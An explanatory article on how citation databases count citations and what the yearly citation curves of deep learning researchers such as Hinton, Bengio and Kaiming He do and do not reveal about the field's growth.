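# Citation counts as evidence of growth and quality in deep learning research

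## What is a citation count, and who does the counting?

A citation is an entry in one document's reference list that points to another document. A paper's citation count is the number of later documents in a given database that cite it, and a researcher's count is usually the sum over their papers. Citation indexes go back to Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index of 1963, which covered 613 journals. Borrego and Urbano (2025) recount in *OpenAlex* that it let readers trace influences from one study to the next and gave evaluators a way to measure a publication's visibility. In deep learning, people now read the number of citations famous researchers receive each calendar year as a sign that the field is growing or levelling off, and they read running totals as a sign that a paper or a person is good.

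Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, webs of simple computing units, with many layers. For decades few researchers believed in it. When Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, his professors thought he was wasting his time on such networks, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published AlexNet, an image-recognition network that "helped launch the deep learning revolution", according to University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. In 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a network design that relies on attention, a technique for weighing the parts of a text against one another. Large language models, which reached the general public with ChatGPT in 2022, are mostly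 Transformers trained on enormous amounts of text.

### From reference list to count

OpenAlex, for example, is a free database that publishes its counting method. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, it first collects a paper's reference list, either from the records that publishers deposit with registries such as Crossref or, for open-access papers, from the PDF. It then searches for each reference among the works already in its database. It tries the DOI first, a permanent identifier that registries assign to a publication. If the reference has no DOI, it uses other details, which is less reliable. Each match adds one citation to the cited work. If the cited work is not in the database, OpenAlex drops the reference.

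A citation can go missing because the database lacks the citing paper, has the paper but not its reference list, or fails to recognise the cited work. None of these problems is rare. In November 2025 Borrego and Urbano found no references in 173.5 million OpenAlex records, 64% of the standard database. Some of those records are items such as library guides, in which few references are expected, but others are documents that do have reference lists. They also report a comparison by Culbert and colleagues of 16.8 million recent publications indexed by all three of OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these publications, about a fifth fewer than Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million), though Culbert and colleagues found it comparable on other measures of coverage.

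The gaps can be far wider for a single paper. Nathan (2026) reported in *Issue Report*, a post to the OpenAlex user forum, that one article had 27 citations on Google Scholar, 23 on Scopus, 20 on Web of Science and 2 on OpenAlex.

### What each database includes

Web of Science, which the company Clarivate sells by subscription, descends from Garfield's index. Its in-house editors choose what it includes. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* reports that it covers more than 22,000 journals plus selected conference proceedings and books, with over 101 million records and 2.6 billion cited references. Preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review, are in a separate index. Boğaziçi University Library's *Research Commons (RC)* notes that even a search of all the databases on the platform skips that index unless the user changes the setting.

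Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004, is a similar subscription database that covers more journals, especially in the social sciences and humanities and in languages other than English. *Assessing and Comparing the Coverage of Italian Publications in OpenCitations* (2026) gives 5.2 million citations in Scopus and 4.5 million in Web of Science for the University of Bologna's publications. Most of that difference arises because Scopus includes more of the university's publications, since the averages per publication are close (36 and 35).

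Google Scholar, also from 2004, relies on software instead of editors to choose what to include. The software crawls the web and indexes whatever looks like scholarship, including journal and conference papers, theses, books, preprints, technical reports and, according to Google Scholar's *Search Help*, "scholarly articles available anywhere across the web". This breadth suits machine learning, but it also makes the counts easier to manipulate. Google gives no bulk access to the records, so nobody outside the company can audit them all. A count can also fall if a citing document disappears from the web or changes to a format that the software cannot parse.

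The nonprofit OurResearch built OpenAlex in 2022 as a successor to Microsoft's discontinued academic database. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists sources including Crossref, PubMed, arXiv (where most machine-learning preprints appear) and thousands of university repositories. Borrego and Urbano counted 271 million works in the standard version and another 192 million lower-quality records in an optional extension. Many third-party profile sites and research studies use OpenAlex because anyone can download all of it.

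Semantic Scholar is a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. It started in 2015 with computer science and now covers more than 200 million papers from all fields, including arXiv preprints. Its software extracts references from the papers' text and labels some citations as highly influential, based on how the citing paper uses the earlier work.

*Scilit with the Integrated Impact Indicator Assessment* (2026) finds that Google Scholar probably has the broadest coverage, followed by OpenAlex, with Web of Science and Scopus well behind. It also describes the quality of Google Scholar's records, and the scholarly standing of some works indexed there, as questionable. A larger count therefore partly reflects the inclusion of different kinds of documents. For example, a master's thesis that cites AlexNet adds one to AlexNet's total on Google Scholar but usually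 adds nothing on Web of Science.

### Why machine learning is hard to count

The older databases were built around journals, but machine learning researchers mostly publish elsewhere. *The State of NLP Literature* (Mohammad, 2019) analysed nearly 45,000 papers on language processing, a neighbouring field that now relies largely on deep learning, and found far more conference and workshop papers than journal papers, as is common in computer science. A database that covers selected journals and few conferences will miss many of the citing papers.

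A typical paper goes up on arXiv first, appears at a conference some months later, and may come out again as a longer journal article. Later authors cite whichever version they find. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* explains that the service groups the versions and pools their citations. The total can be less than the sum of the separate counts. In an example from Google Scholar's help page on profiles, an author merges a version with 27 citations and one with 4 and gets 30, because one later paper cites both. OpenAlex tries to do the same, and its *Locations* describes matching the preprint, accepted manuscript and published article into one work as "the core job of building the catalog".

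*A new methodology for comparing Google Scholar and Scopus* (2015) found exact duplicates in only 0.2 to 0.3% of Google Scholar documents and 0.6% of Scopus documents, and concluded that double counting hardly affected citation counts in its samples. Duplicate records can be a bigger problem for famous works with many versions than for the average paper. *Does Google Scholar contain all highly cited documents (1950-2013)?* (2014) found 164 stray records of Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory besides the main entry, with 3,714 potential citations between them. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article that OpenAlex held as two separate works, one with 66,550 citations and one with 3,729, while the journal's own website showed 3,473.

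The same thing has happened to one of the best-known papers in deep learning. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The paper had more than 105,000 citations on Google Scholar in November 2025, according to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*. The count is much lower on AnswerThis, a literature-search site whose researcher profiles draw on OpenAlex. A July 2025 copy of AnswerThis' *Yoshua Bengio* lists the paper with 23,354 citations. A June 2026 copy has two records of the paper, one dated 2017 with 21,715 citations and one dated 2020 with 11,829. Together they have about 33,500, a third of the Google Scholar figure. The split therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest must come from documents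 that OpenAlex lacks, references that it failed to match, or further records of the paper that are not on the profile.

### Whose papers are they?

Counting a person's citations also requires deciding which papers are theirs. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals that its software uses: similar names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns and ORCID, an identifier that researchers can register for themselves. It also describes two kinds of error, splitting one person's papers across several profiles and merging several people into one. Borrego and Urbano found the economist Claudia Goldin's work split across three profiles. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported a case of merging in which the OpenAlex record for an author of a paper on metallic alloys pointed to a proteomics researcher. Google Scholar also relies on a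 statistical model, but researchers can add, delete and merge entries in their own profiles, so accuracy depends a good deal on their diligence.

In March 2026 Geoffrey Hinton had about 1.01 million citations on Google Scholar. That May, Profalytics' *Geoffrey E. Hinton*, a profile page that takes its data from OpenAlex, gave 448,000. Profalytics tells its users to expect Google Scholar's counts to be 1.5 to 3 times higher, because OpenAlex does not index theses, books and unpublished reports, and Hinton's ratio of about 2.3 falls within that range. The page also lists two 2026 papers among his recent works, "Sustainable and Affordable AI Healthcare Innovations" and "Cybersecurity and Data Privacy in AI Healthcare Systems", both about small healthcare companies. They are almost certainly not his. Either the software confused him with somebody else or somebody deposited them under his name.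 Neither paper has been cited, so they don't affect his citation total, but they do inflate his publication count. The page also lists several genuine items twice.

Errors of this kind change totals when they involve famous papers. The table shows three archived copies of the AnswerThis profiles. Each copy is dated by the month it was archived, which may not be the month of the data, so the rows are ordered by the citation count for "Deep learning", a 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Bengio and Hinton.

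| Copy stored | Citations of "Deep learning" | Bengio's publications | Bengio's total | Hinton's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 67,910 | 1,509 | 502,483 | 462,194 |
| June 2026 | 75,636 | 1,290 | 479,505 | 441,068 |
| May 2026 | 78,074 | 1,276 | 440,982 | 447,968 |

Between the first row and the last, the review gained more than 10,000 citations while Bengio's total fell by more than 60,000. Citations accumulate, so a falling total is a sign of changes in record-keeping. In the May copy, AnswerThis no longer lists the 2017 record of the adversarial networks paper or a much-cited paper on machine translation. The June copy credits those two records with about 36,000 citations, nearly all of the 38,500 drop between the last two rows. Bengio's listed affiliation also changed. He founded the Montreal institute Mila, but the June copy places him at a university centre in the Algerian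 town of Mila, and the May copy places him in Wellington, New Zealand. Hinton's total changed less, falling from 462,194 in AnswerThis' *Geoffrey E. Hinton* to 441,068 before rising to 447,968.

### Totals, yearly citations and the h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 as a way to sum up a career without letting one famous paper dominate. It is the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 18, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because the fourth paper has at least 4 citations but the fifth has fewer than 5. The h-index would still be 4 if the top paper had 5,000 citations. If a database split the third paper into two records with 3 citations each, the list would become 50, 18, 4, 3, 3, 1, and the h-index would drop to 3, although the total would not change. Errors in the database can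 therefore distort the h-index, which also has faults of its own. Google Scholar profiles show the h-index next to the total number of citations and the i10-index, which Google Scholar (2011) defines as the number of articles with at least ten citations.

Yearly citation counts show whether attention to a paper is rising or falling, while its total never falls unless records are lost. A paper that receives 100, 300, 300 and 200 citations in its first four years has running totals of 100, 400, 700 and 900, so the total keeps growing even after yearly citations drop. Yearly counts are harder to get right, though. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) warns that a Google Scholar publication may have a total while its stored yearly history lacks one or more years. OpenAlex's ready-made yearly series covers only about the last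 ten years, according to its *Authors Overview*, so it starts after AlexNet.

Even a perfect yearly series of citation counts would measure research activity (how much work people are doing) more directly than research progress (how much new and useful knowledge that work produces). If a field publishes 10,000 papers in a year and each lists 40 references, those papers make 400,000 citations, whether or not any of them contains a breakthrough.

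## What do the yearly citation curves of leading deep learning researchers show?

Google Scholar profiles chart a researcher's citations by year. On Geoffrey Hinton's profile, archived on 2 March 2026, the count stayed between 3,000 and 4,500 a year through the 1990s and was about 5,000 in 2010. It then rose twentyfold by 2021 and has nearly levelled off since.

The table gives yearly citation counts from 2010. Growth is the percentage change from the year before. For example, Hinton received 5,488 citations in 2011 and 6,776 in 2012, an increase of 1,288, or 23%.

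| Year | Citations | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5,038 | – | – |
| 2011 | 5,488 | 450 | 9% |
| 2012 | 6,776 | 1,288 | 23% |
| 2013 | 9,875 | 3,099 | 46% |
| 2014 | 12,761 | 2,886 | 29% |
| 2015 | 18,659 | 5,898 | 46% |
| 2016 | 29,880 | 11,221 | 60% |
| 2017 | 43,376 | 13,496 | 45% |
| 2018 | 63,219 | 19,843 | 46% |
| 2019 | 80,255 | 17,036 | 27% |
| 2020 | 89,529 | 9,274 | 12% |
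| 2021 | 100,741 | 11,212 | 13% |
| 2022 | 103,032 | 2,291 | 2% |
| 2023 | 106,958 | 3,926 | 4% |
| 2024 | 109,739 | 2,781 | 3% |
| 2025 | 116,858 | 7,119 | 6% |

Yearly citations to leading deep learning researchers began climbing around the time AlexNet appeared and grew fastest from 2015 to 2018, at 45 to 60% a year. Growth averaged 49% a year between 2014 and 2018, enough to double yearly citations every 21 months. It slowed to an average of just under 4% a year between 2021 and 2025, a rate at which doubling takes nearly 19 years.

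Growth slowed before the bars began to look flat in about 2022. Hinton's largest increase came in 2018, when he received almost 20,000 more citations than in 2017. The 2020 increase was less than half that. His yearly growth fell from 46% in 2018 to 12% in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Some slowdown was unavoidable. If growth had stayed at 46% after 2018, Hinton would have received about 880,000 citations in 2025 alone, seven and a half times the actual number. The curve is odd because growth fell almost to zero, and did so during the boom in large language models.

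Even so, the five years from 2021 to 2025 brought Hinton about 537,000 citations, more than half of his total in March 2026.

### Why the current year's bar is always too low

A profile copied on 2 March 2026 covers at most 61 days of that year. At his 2025 rate of 320 citations a day, Hinton would gain about 19,500 citations in that time. His 2026 bar would then be a sixth as tall as his 2025 bar, even though his citation rate had not changed. Such a chart appears to show a collapse in spring, and in July it still appears to show a fall by half.

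Multiplying the partial count by 365 and dividing by the number of days elapsed adjusts for the incomplete year, but not for the time Google's software needs to find new documents and read their reference lists. Some papers from December 2025 were probably still missing from the index in early March, so the 2025 bar was probably a little too short as well.

Citations added late affect the interpretation of the curve more when growth is slow. If they raise Hinton's 2025 count by 2%, growth for that year goes from 6.5% to 8.6%. If they raise it by 5%, growth goes to 11.8%, about the same as in 2020. An extra 5% in 2016 would have raised growth from 60% to 68%, which would not have changed how people read the chart. The 2024 count may also gain late citations, which would cancel part of the effect, but the small upturn in 2025 could still be larger than it looks.

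### Bengio, LeCun, He and Sutskever

Yoshua Bengio and Hinton were cited almost equally often in 2018. That September, Mila's *Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist with the most recent citations per day* (2018) announced that Bengio led all computer scientists in citations per day over the previous year, followed by Hinton and Yann LeCun. He was still first in December's list, according to a later notice from Mila. The list was on Bengio's own pages at the Université de Montréal.

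Analytics India Magazine's *Meet The World's Most-Cited Deep Learning Researchers* lists Bengio with 131 citations a day, Hinton with 127 and LeCun with 62. Next came Andrew Zisserman, a computer vision researcher at Oxford, with 59, the genome researcher David Haussler with 48, and Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, with 43. Hinton's rate comes to about 46,400 citations a year, which is between his 2017 and 2018 totals on Google Scholar. A twelve-month window ending during 2018 would give roughly that figure, so the ranking and his profile agree reasonably well.

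Bengio's lead over Hinton grew from 3% in the 2018 list to 23% in 2024. Press reports of Bengio's millionth citation put his 2024 figure at about 135,000, compared with Hinton's 109,739.

Yoshua Bengio's yearly citations have probably levelled off too. COINTURK FINANCE's *Yoshua Bengio Achieves Historic Citation Milestone*, which appears to be a rewrite of another outlet's story, credits him with more than 730,000 citations in recent years. This seems to be his Google Scholar count since the start of 2020. If so, he averaged about 125,000 citations a year up to October 2025, and his 2024 count was only about 8% above that average. If his citations had kept growing as fast as they did in 2018, it would have been about 50% above.

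Kaiming He, a computer scientist at MIT, reached comparable numbers from a later start. He is best known for deep residual networks (ResNets), which made it practical to train networks with far more layers. In August 2025 he had 730,000 citations, 610,000 of them from the past five years, according to *IE PhD Alumnus Kaiming He ranked the fifth most highly cited scientist* (2025), a page from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where he took his doctorate. The five-year figure probably comes from Google Scholar's recent column, which starts on 1 January and would therefore cover five years and eight months. That gives an average of about 108,000 citations a year, close to Hinton's 104,000 for 2020 to 2025, rather than the 122,000 a year it would be over exactly five years. The average doesn't show whether He's citations are still rising.

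OpenAlex provides the best comparison for Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's co-author on AlexNet, though its totals are usually lower than Google Scholar's. In November 2026, ResearchBoard's *Find scientists by name, topic, country, field or university*, which ranks researchers using OpenAlex data, gave him 574,988 citations. It ranked Bengio first among deep learning researchers, about 9,500 citations ahead of He, who was a further 60,000 ahead of Hinton. LeCun was not in its top 20.

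| Researcher | Citations per day, 2018 list | Google Scholar total | Part of that total since 2020 | OpenAlex total, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 131 | 1 million (October 2025) | over 730,000 | 756,711 |
| Hinton | 127 | 1.01 million (March 2026) | 627,000 to the end of 2025 | 686,730 |
| LeCun | 62 | – | – | outside top 20 |
| He | outside top six | 730,000 (August 2025) | about 610,000 | 747,191 |
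| Sutskever | outside top six | – | – | 574,988 |

Filling the gaps by subtracting one dated OpenAlex total from the next gives implausible results. Hinton's OpenAlex total grew by 239,000 in six months, to about 448,000 in May 2026. On Google Scholar he needs more than two years to collect that many citations, so most of the increase must come from changes to the OpenAlex database.

The daily figures are no more reliable. ResearchBoard shows Bengio gaining 1,878 citations in a single day. At that rate he would gain about 685,000 in a year, five times his reported 2024 figure on Google Scholar. OpenAlex probably adds citations in batches, which can include references from papers that are years old. A yearly curve should count each citation in the year the citing paper was published, regardless of when the database found it.

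### The millionth citation

Bengio passed one million citations on Google Scholar in October 2025. Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025) calls him the first living scientist to do so. Scientific American, which reprinted a report from the journal *Nature*, called him the first person. According to COINTURK FINANCE, he was not the first person, because the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who died in 1984, had already passed the mark.

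Hinton was close behind. He had about 1.01 million citations on 2 March 2026 and was gaining about 10,000 a month at his 2025 rate, so he probably reached a million around the start of February.

Neither man has reached a million citations on OpenAlex. Only Douglas Altman, a medical statistician who died in 2018, is above that figure in ResearchBoard's list. Bengio is fourth.

A million citations is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers a field produces. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) compares the generative adversarial networks paper that Bengio co-wrote, which has 105,000 citations, with Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity, which has 11,000. Few people would call the first paper nearly ten times as important. Daniel Sage, a mathematician at the University at Buffalo whom COINTURK FINANCE quotes, warns that comparisons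 between fields can mislead because some fields publish faster and have larger audiences.

Institutions have been less cautious. Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, said in Mila's announcement that the count "reflects the extensive impact" of Bengio's research. That may well be true, but Mila has an interest in saying so. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, told *Nature* that Bengio's track record was "clearly outstanding". He also called raw citation counts "crude metrics" and said that universities should not use such rankings for marketing. The announcements about Bengio's citations per day and He's place in a world ranking come close to that kind of marketing.

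### Popularity or saturation?

He told *Nature* that Bengio's achievement highlights "the tremendous growth in popularity of machine learning". Good evidence supports this reading. *Nature* found earlier in 2025 that eight of the ten most-cited papers of this century were on machine learning, with the ResNet paper in first place. COINTURK FINANCE reports that citations have also risen for researchers at the edge of AI, and mentions the mathematician Terence Tao. If the rise extends to people who do not work mainly on neural networks, it cannot be due only to the merits of Bengio's and Hinton's papers. Sage thinks the field's popularity and the papers' merits both play a part, and calls the milestone a sign of "the hotness of the field and the quality of the work".

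But He was commenting on a total, and totals are a poor guide to recent growth. If Hinton's yearly citations had stayed at their 2021 level of 100,741, his total at the end of 2025 would have been about 34,000 (3%) lower, and he would have reached a million about four months later. The milestone is therefore evidence that machine learning became much more popular during the 2010s, but it is almost no evidence about whether that popularity was still growing in 2025.

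The yearly bars for Hinton's citations form an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then very little. Quantities approaching a ceiling often flatten this way, which is called saturation. Someone who treats his citations as a gauge of deep learning as a whole could therefore reach the gloomier conclusion that the field saturated around 2021.

People have sometimes declared deep learning to be in decline on evidence other than citations. An early example is a 2018 VentureBeat article in which Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, predicted an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding of the kind the field had been through before. He argued that image-recognition networks had stopped improving much even with 100 times the computing power that AlexNet used, and that self-driving cars were far behind their makers' promises. He also relied on signs of the field's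 mood. New papers seemed to him more "evolutionary" than "revolutionary", and Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, had gone from 0.67 tweets a day in 2017 to 0.26 in 2018.

Ng's tweets are weak evidence, because his rate had also halved in 2015, to 0.32 a day, and then reached 0.80 in 2016. Piekniewski wrote in May, but he avoided the problem of the unfinished year by comparing rates per day. Judging the field by Hinton's citations would have led to the opposite conclusion, since his yearly count rose by more in 2018 than in any other year in the table.

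The winter didn't come. Language models improved rapidly, and Hinton's citations grew most slowly in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. So the curve was a fair guide to the field's growth in 2018, when it was rising steeply and the field was expanding, but a bad one in 2022. The rapid progress in language models is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field was saturated. The lines of research closest to Hinton's own papers may have matured while work on language models took off, but one person's yearly totals can't confirm or rule that out, because his citations can also level off if researchers in a growing field cite newer papers instead.

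Hinton's citations were also flat in the 1990s, at 3,000 to 4,500 a year, but few people worked on neural networks then, whereas a great many did during his later plateau. His 2025 figure is at least 26 times as high as in the 1990s, so the earlier plateau was a poor guide to the next thirty years.

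## Why can a researcher's citations level off while the field keeps growing?

Paper counts can help show whether deep learning stopped growing around 2021. Nobody has a clean count for deep learning alone, but good counts exist for AI as a whole. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and about 258,000 for 2024, an average growth of 8.8% a year. Growth slowed to 6.3% in 2024, but Hinton's citations grew less than half as fast that year.

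The count comes from OpenAlex and covers only English-language computer science publications, of which AI made up 40.9% in 2024. Software identifies AI papers from details such as titles and abstracts, using a list of 15,000 topics. A cancer study that uses a neural network to read scans probably isn't counted, so the figures understate how far deep learning has spread into other subjects.

### Papers, people and preprints

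The number of conference papers on AI grew from roughly 37,000 in 2013 to roughly 62,000 in 2024, but their share of all AI publications fell from 36.6% to 23.8%. Some of the fall may be temporary, because a paper is often on arXiv for months before OpenAlex links it to a conference. The 16 large AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks drew about 101,000 people in 2025, including 26,000 at NeurIPS, the largest. These totals include online attendees, whom organisers find hard to count.

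| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 8.8% |
| AI conference papers | 37,000 (2013) | 62,000 (2024) | 4.7% |
| arXiv submissions, all subjects | 9,869 (September 2016) | 20,569 (September 2024) | 9.6% |
| arXiv submissions, all subjects | 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) | 40% |

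The best figures on the number of researchers cover all of science. *Methods to account for citation inflation in research evaluation* (Petersen, Pan and colleagues, 2019) used World Bank data to show that the number of researchers grew by an average of 3.5% a year in European countries and 5.3% a year elsewhere from 1997 to 2016. The number of scientific papers grew by about 4% a year over a longer period, so for a long time the extra papers came largely from extra researchers.

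That may no longer be true. ArXiv submissions took eight years to double after September 2016 and then nearly doubled again in two, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog. The number of researchers can't have grown that fast. Boboris acknowledges that AI tools are part of the explanation.

Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, wrote that computer science submissions had sextupled in those two years. This can't be right. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose by about 19,800 across all subjects, so unless other subjects shrank, computer science could have sextupled only if it started below 4,000 a month. That would be less than a fifth of the total, and its real share was much larger. The figure probably comes from arXiv's AI category, one of many within computer science, which the biologist Avasthi (2026) reports grew more than sixfold.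 Authors choose their categories, so some of that growth may be work they would once have filed elsewhere.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose only 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. The limit applies to the person who submits, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

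### Three factors in a yearly count

A person's yearly citations can be written as the product of three numbers:

yearly citations = papers published that year × references per paper × citation share

The number of citations a researcher receives in a year equals the number of papers published that year, times the average number of references per paper, times the share of those references that go to the researcher's work. This formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing, but it separates changes in the field from changes in the researcher's place in it.

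In an invented example, a field publishes 100,000 papers in one year with 30 references each, and 3% of those references go to one researcher. In a later year, the field publishes twice as many papers with longer reference lists, but the researcher's share has fallen to 1.2%.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| References per paper | 30 | 40 | 1.3 |
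| References made | 3,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 2.7 |
| Citation share | 3% | 1.2% | 0.4 |
| Citations received | 90,000 | 96,000 | 1.07 |

The researcher's chart would look nearly flat, although the field makes 2.7 times as many references as before.

A researcher's citations level off when their share of the field's references falls about as fast as the total number of references rises. AI publications have recently grown by 6 to 9% a year. Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) estimate in *The Memory of Science* that reference lists in the natural sciences grow by 1.8% a year. If lists in AI lengthen at the same pace, a researcher with level citations loses 8 to 10% of their share every year, and a third or more within five years.

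A falling share is more likely to offset the field's growth year after year if the growth happens in a different part of the field. Suppose the 3 million references in the example come from image-recognition papers, which still give the researcher 90,000 citations. The 5 million additional references come from new papers on language models, and only 0.12% of those references are to the researcher's work. That adds 6,000 citations, for a total of 96,000 and an overall share of 1.2%. The total stays nearly flat because the language-model papers rarely cite the researcher, even though the researcher's standing in image recognition hasn't changed.

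Applying the formula to real data takes some care. One reference to AlexNet counts in full for each of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, so the shares of all researchers add up to far more than 100%. Famous deep learning researchers also receive many citations from medicine, physics and other fields. Each field has its own number of papers and its own share, so the citations from each have to be calculated separately and then added.

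### Why a share falls

Newer papers compete with older ones for places in the same reference lists. Pan and colleagues built a simulation in which the chance that a new paper cites an older one depends on how many citations the older paper already has and on the fifth power of the number of papers published in the same year as the older paper. Because each year produces more papers than the last, the second factor favours recent work.

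Based on citations alone, a paper with 10,000 citations is about 94 times as likely to receive the next citation in the simulation as a paper with 100. If the more cited paper is ten years older, the age penalty cuts this to 18 times when the number of papers grows by 3.3% a year, the rate used in the simulation. At AI's growth rate of 8.8% a year, it would be only 1.4 times.

The last figure is an extrapolation and is probably exaggerated. Pan and colleagues chose the fifth power because it reproduced the pattern in science as a whole, and they built the crowding-out into the model, so the simulation can't prove that it happens. Their data on real papers from 1965 to 2012 show a less dramatic change. Work more than about six years old gained share in reference lists at the expense of the newest papers, except for the very oldest work, which lost share. AlexNet turned six in 2018, so if AI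 had followed the general pattern, papers of its age would have been gaining share as a group during Hinton's plateau. But the group also takes in more papers every year, so any one of them can lose share while the group gains.

Researchers who start publishing less have fewer recent papers to cite, but the effect takes years to appear. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each paper receives 100 citations a year for ten years and then none. Someone who has long published 20 papers a year has 200 papers still being cited, for a total of 20,000 citations a year. If they cut back to 5 papers a year, then five years later they have 125 papers still being cited, for a total of 12,500. But if the field's references grow by 10% a year and each paper's citations grow at the same rate, the 12,500 becomes about 20,000. The researcher's annual citations stay roughly level over those five years,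 even though they publish three quarters fewer papers each year.

New papers matter less to the citation counts of researchers whose totals depend on a few highly cited papers. In the May 2026 copy of Hinton's AnswerThis profile, the 2015 review "Deep learning" accounts for 17% of his citations. Whether authors keep citing that review affects his citation chart more than anything he has published since.

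Researchers also cite old work less when they stop using it, which can happen even in a field that isn't growing. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time, which revived interest in such networks. Within about ten years, most researchers had found that they could train all the layers at once and had dropped the method. Researchers may still cite such a paper as history, but few need it to describe their own work.

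### Ideas too familiar to cite

Some work loses citations because it is so widely used. An idea can become such common knowledge that researchers no longer cite its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation" in 1968. Most papers that train a neural network rely on backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection, but few cite the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams that made it popular.

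Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured the effect in the full text of about a million papers, most of them on arXiv. They counted a hidden citation when a later paper used a topic's catchphrase but cited none of the topic's foundational papers. They sorted phrases into topics with a statistical model. A phrase was a catchphrase if at least 95% of its uses pointed to a single topic, and a paper was foundational if it received at least 5% of the topic's citations. As a check, they asked specialists to name the foundational papers for some of the topics, and their method had found nine out of ten of them.

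In four physics topics they examined closely, hidden citations made up 35% to 66% of all the credit they detected. Their foundational papers had about one hidden citation for every ordinary one overall. They call the figures for single papers provisional, because their method measures credit for a whole topic and then has to divide it among papers. They found the same pattern in computer science, including deep reinforcement learning, which trains deep networks by trial and error.

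The chance that a paper mentioning an idea also cites its source fell by about 20% over 20 years, or a little over 1% a year. A researcher with level citations in a growing AI field loses 8 to 10% of their share of citations a year, so at that pace obliteration (mentioning an idea without citing its source) explains only a small part of the loss. It may happen faster in deep learning, because Meng and colleagues found that authors were less likely to cite an idea's source the more often papers mentioned the idea (a correlation of −0.61), and few ideas are mentioned as often as those behind neural networks. The total number of citations a topic had received made almost no difference to whether authors cited the source.

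Researchers can still gain citations when people stop citing their original papers, because people often cite a book or a review instead, and the same researchers may have helped write it. For one of the physics topics, the most common substitute was a review co-written by researchers who had written the foundational papers. The 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton is a natural substitute of the same kind, so some people who no longer cite one of Hinton's early papers probably still add to his total.

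### Citations that rise on their own

A researcher's citations can also rise without their reputation growing, because a constant share of the field's references yields more citations as the total number of references grows. This is called citation inflation. Petersen and colleagues estimate that the number of references in the sciences grows by 5.6% a year, which doubles it about every 12 years. At that rate, a researcher who always received 1% of the references in a field that starts with a million a year would go from 10,000 citations a year to 20,000 in about 12 years.

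*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) gives a slightly lower growth rate of 5.1% a year, the sum of 3.3% growth in the number of papers and 1.8% growth in the length of reference lists. The doubling time at that rate is 13.6 years. Both estimates use Web of Science data, so they are hardly independent, and neither is specific to AI.

Hinton's citations grew by an average of just under 4% a year from 2021 to 2025, slower than citation inflation at either rate. If the older estimates still hold, his share of all scientific references was probably falling.

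Inflation also raises the number of citations a paper needs to count as highly cited. Petersen and colleagues counted citations in the first ten years after publication. By that measure, a science paper from 1965 needed just under 100 to be in the top 1% for its year, and one from 2000 needed 200.

Their correction works like an adjustment for inflation. They multiply the citations received in a given year by the number of papers published in 2010 and divide by the number published in that year. For example, two articles published in *Research Policy* in 1974 might each have 20 citations, the first receiving one a year from the start and the second one a year from 1994 to 2013. After the correction, the first would have 78 citations and the second 39.

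We can adjust Hinton's chart in the same way, using the AI Index figures. There were about 2.5 times as many AI publications in 2024 as in 2013, so his 9,875 citations in 2013 are equivalent to about 25,000 at the 2024 rate. After this adjustment, his yearly citations rose 4.4-fold from 2013 to 2024 instead of 11-fold, and the 3% rise from 2023 to 2024 becomes a fall of about 3.5%. These figures are rough because much of the work that cites him lies outside the AI Index count.

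The correction adjusts for the growing number of papers but not for longer reference lists, so some inflation remains. It uses the number of papers because one paper can cite another only once, so an article can't gain more citations in a year than there are new papers. That limit doesn't apply to a researcher, because one paper can cite ten of their articles. The citation share removes both kinds of growth by dividing by all the references.

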